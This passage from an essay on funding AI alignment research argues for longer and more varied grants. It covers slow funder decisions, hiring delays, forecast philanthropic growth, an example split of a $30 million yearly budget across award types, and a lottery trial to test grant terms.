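Slow decisions also weaken the case for short grants, which need funders who can decide on renewals in weeks. An SFF round takes six to eight months, so a researcher with a 12-month grant would have to apply between the fourth and sixth month to avoid a gap in funding, before they had much to show. SFF's main round also has only one deadline a year. Past support gives them no assurance, since SFF requires a new application and changes its evaluators from round to round. Speculation grants can fill part of the gap. Lightcone Commons plans to run a round about every three months, which would help more.

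Applicants have also complained about the length of grants. Before the Alignment Project's first deadline, one pointed out that projects had to start within two weeks of the decision, which left no time to recruit, and that any delay in hiring would use up time in a project of 4 to 18 months. The institute answered that teams could add recruitment time to their plans. Others asked whether a grant could pay for a PhD student beyond the end of the project, and learned that the scheme isn't meant to cover a full four-year doctorate. If hiring takes six months, a new researcher can work for half a year on a one-year grant and a year and a half on a two-year grant. Doubling the term then triples the researcher's working time, whether or not longer grants encourage risk-taking.

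An expected increase in funding may also strengthen the case for longer grants. The Transformative AI Fund cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that wealth from AI companies could add $37–100 billion a year to intended philanthropic spending, and that much of the early money would go to making the arrival of powerful AI go well. Even a small part of that would be far more than the field now receives. Longer grants usually mean fewer new awards each year, but that matters less if the field is short of good people, teams and reviewers rather than money. The forecast may be wrong, and the new fund has started with only about $1 million, enough for six or seven grants of $150,000.

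A funder that isn't sure how much time is left could give several kinds of award. The example below splits $30 million a year.

| Award | Yearly budget | Size and term | New awards a year | Running at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First grants for newcomers | $6 million | $100,000 for one year | 60 | 60 |
| Team grants | $12 million | $400,000 a year for three years | 10 | 30 |
| Long awards for proven researchers | $12 million | $800,000 a year for five years | 3 | 15 |

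The funder makes 73 awards a year, compared with 105 if it supported the same people and teams on one-year terms. It can learn about newcomers at low cost, and it reserves HHMI-style terms for people like those HHMI chose. Someone who expects AI to transform research by 2030 would move money from the long awards to the other two kinds, while someone who thinks 2050 is more likely would do the opposite. To make the team grants more forgiving, the funder could let teams drop their original plans without asking, and pay for six more months when it decides not to renew a grant.

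It could also test the grant terms by using a lottery when two teams look equally good, to decide which gets three years of funding at once and which gets one year at a time with a review each time. By the earlier calculation, a trial needs about 70 awards in total to detect a doubling of output. One funder making ten team grants a year would need seven years. Five such funders together would need less than a year and a half, but if the gains took as long to appear as HHMI's did, they would not see them until about 2033.
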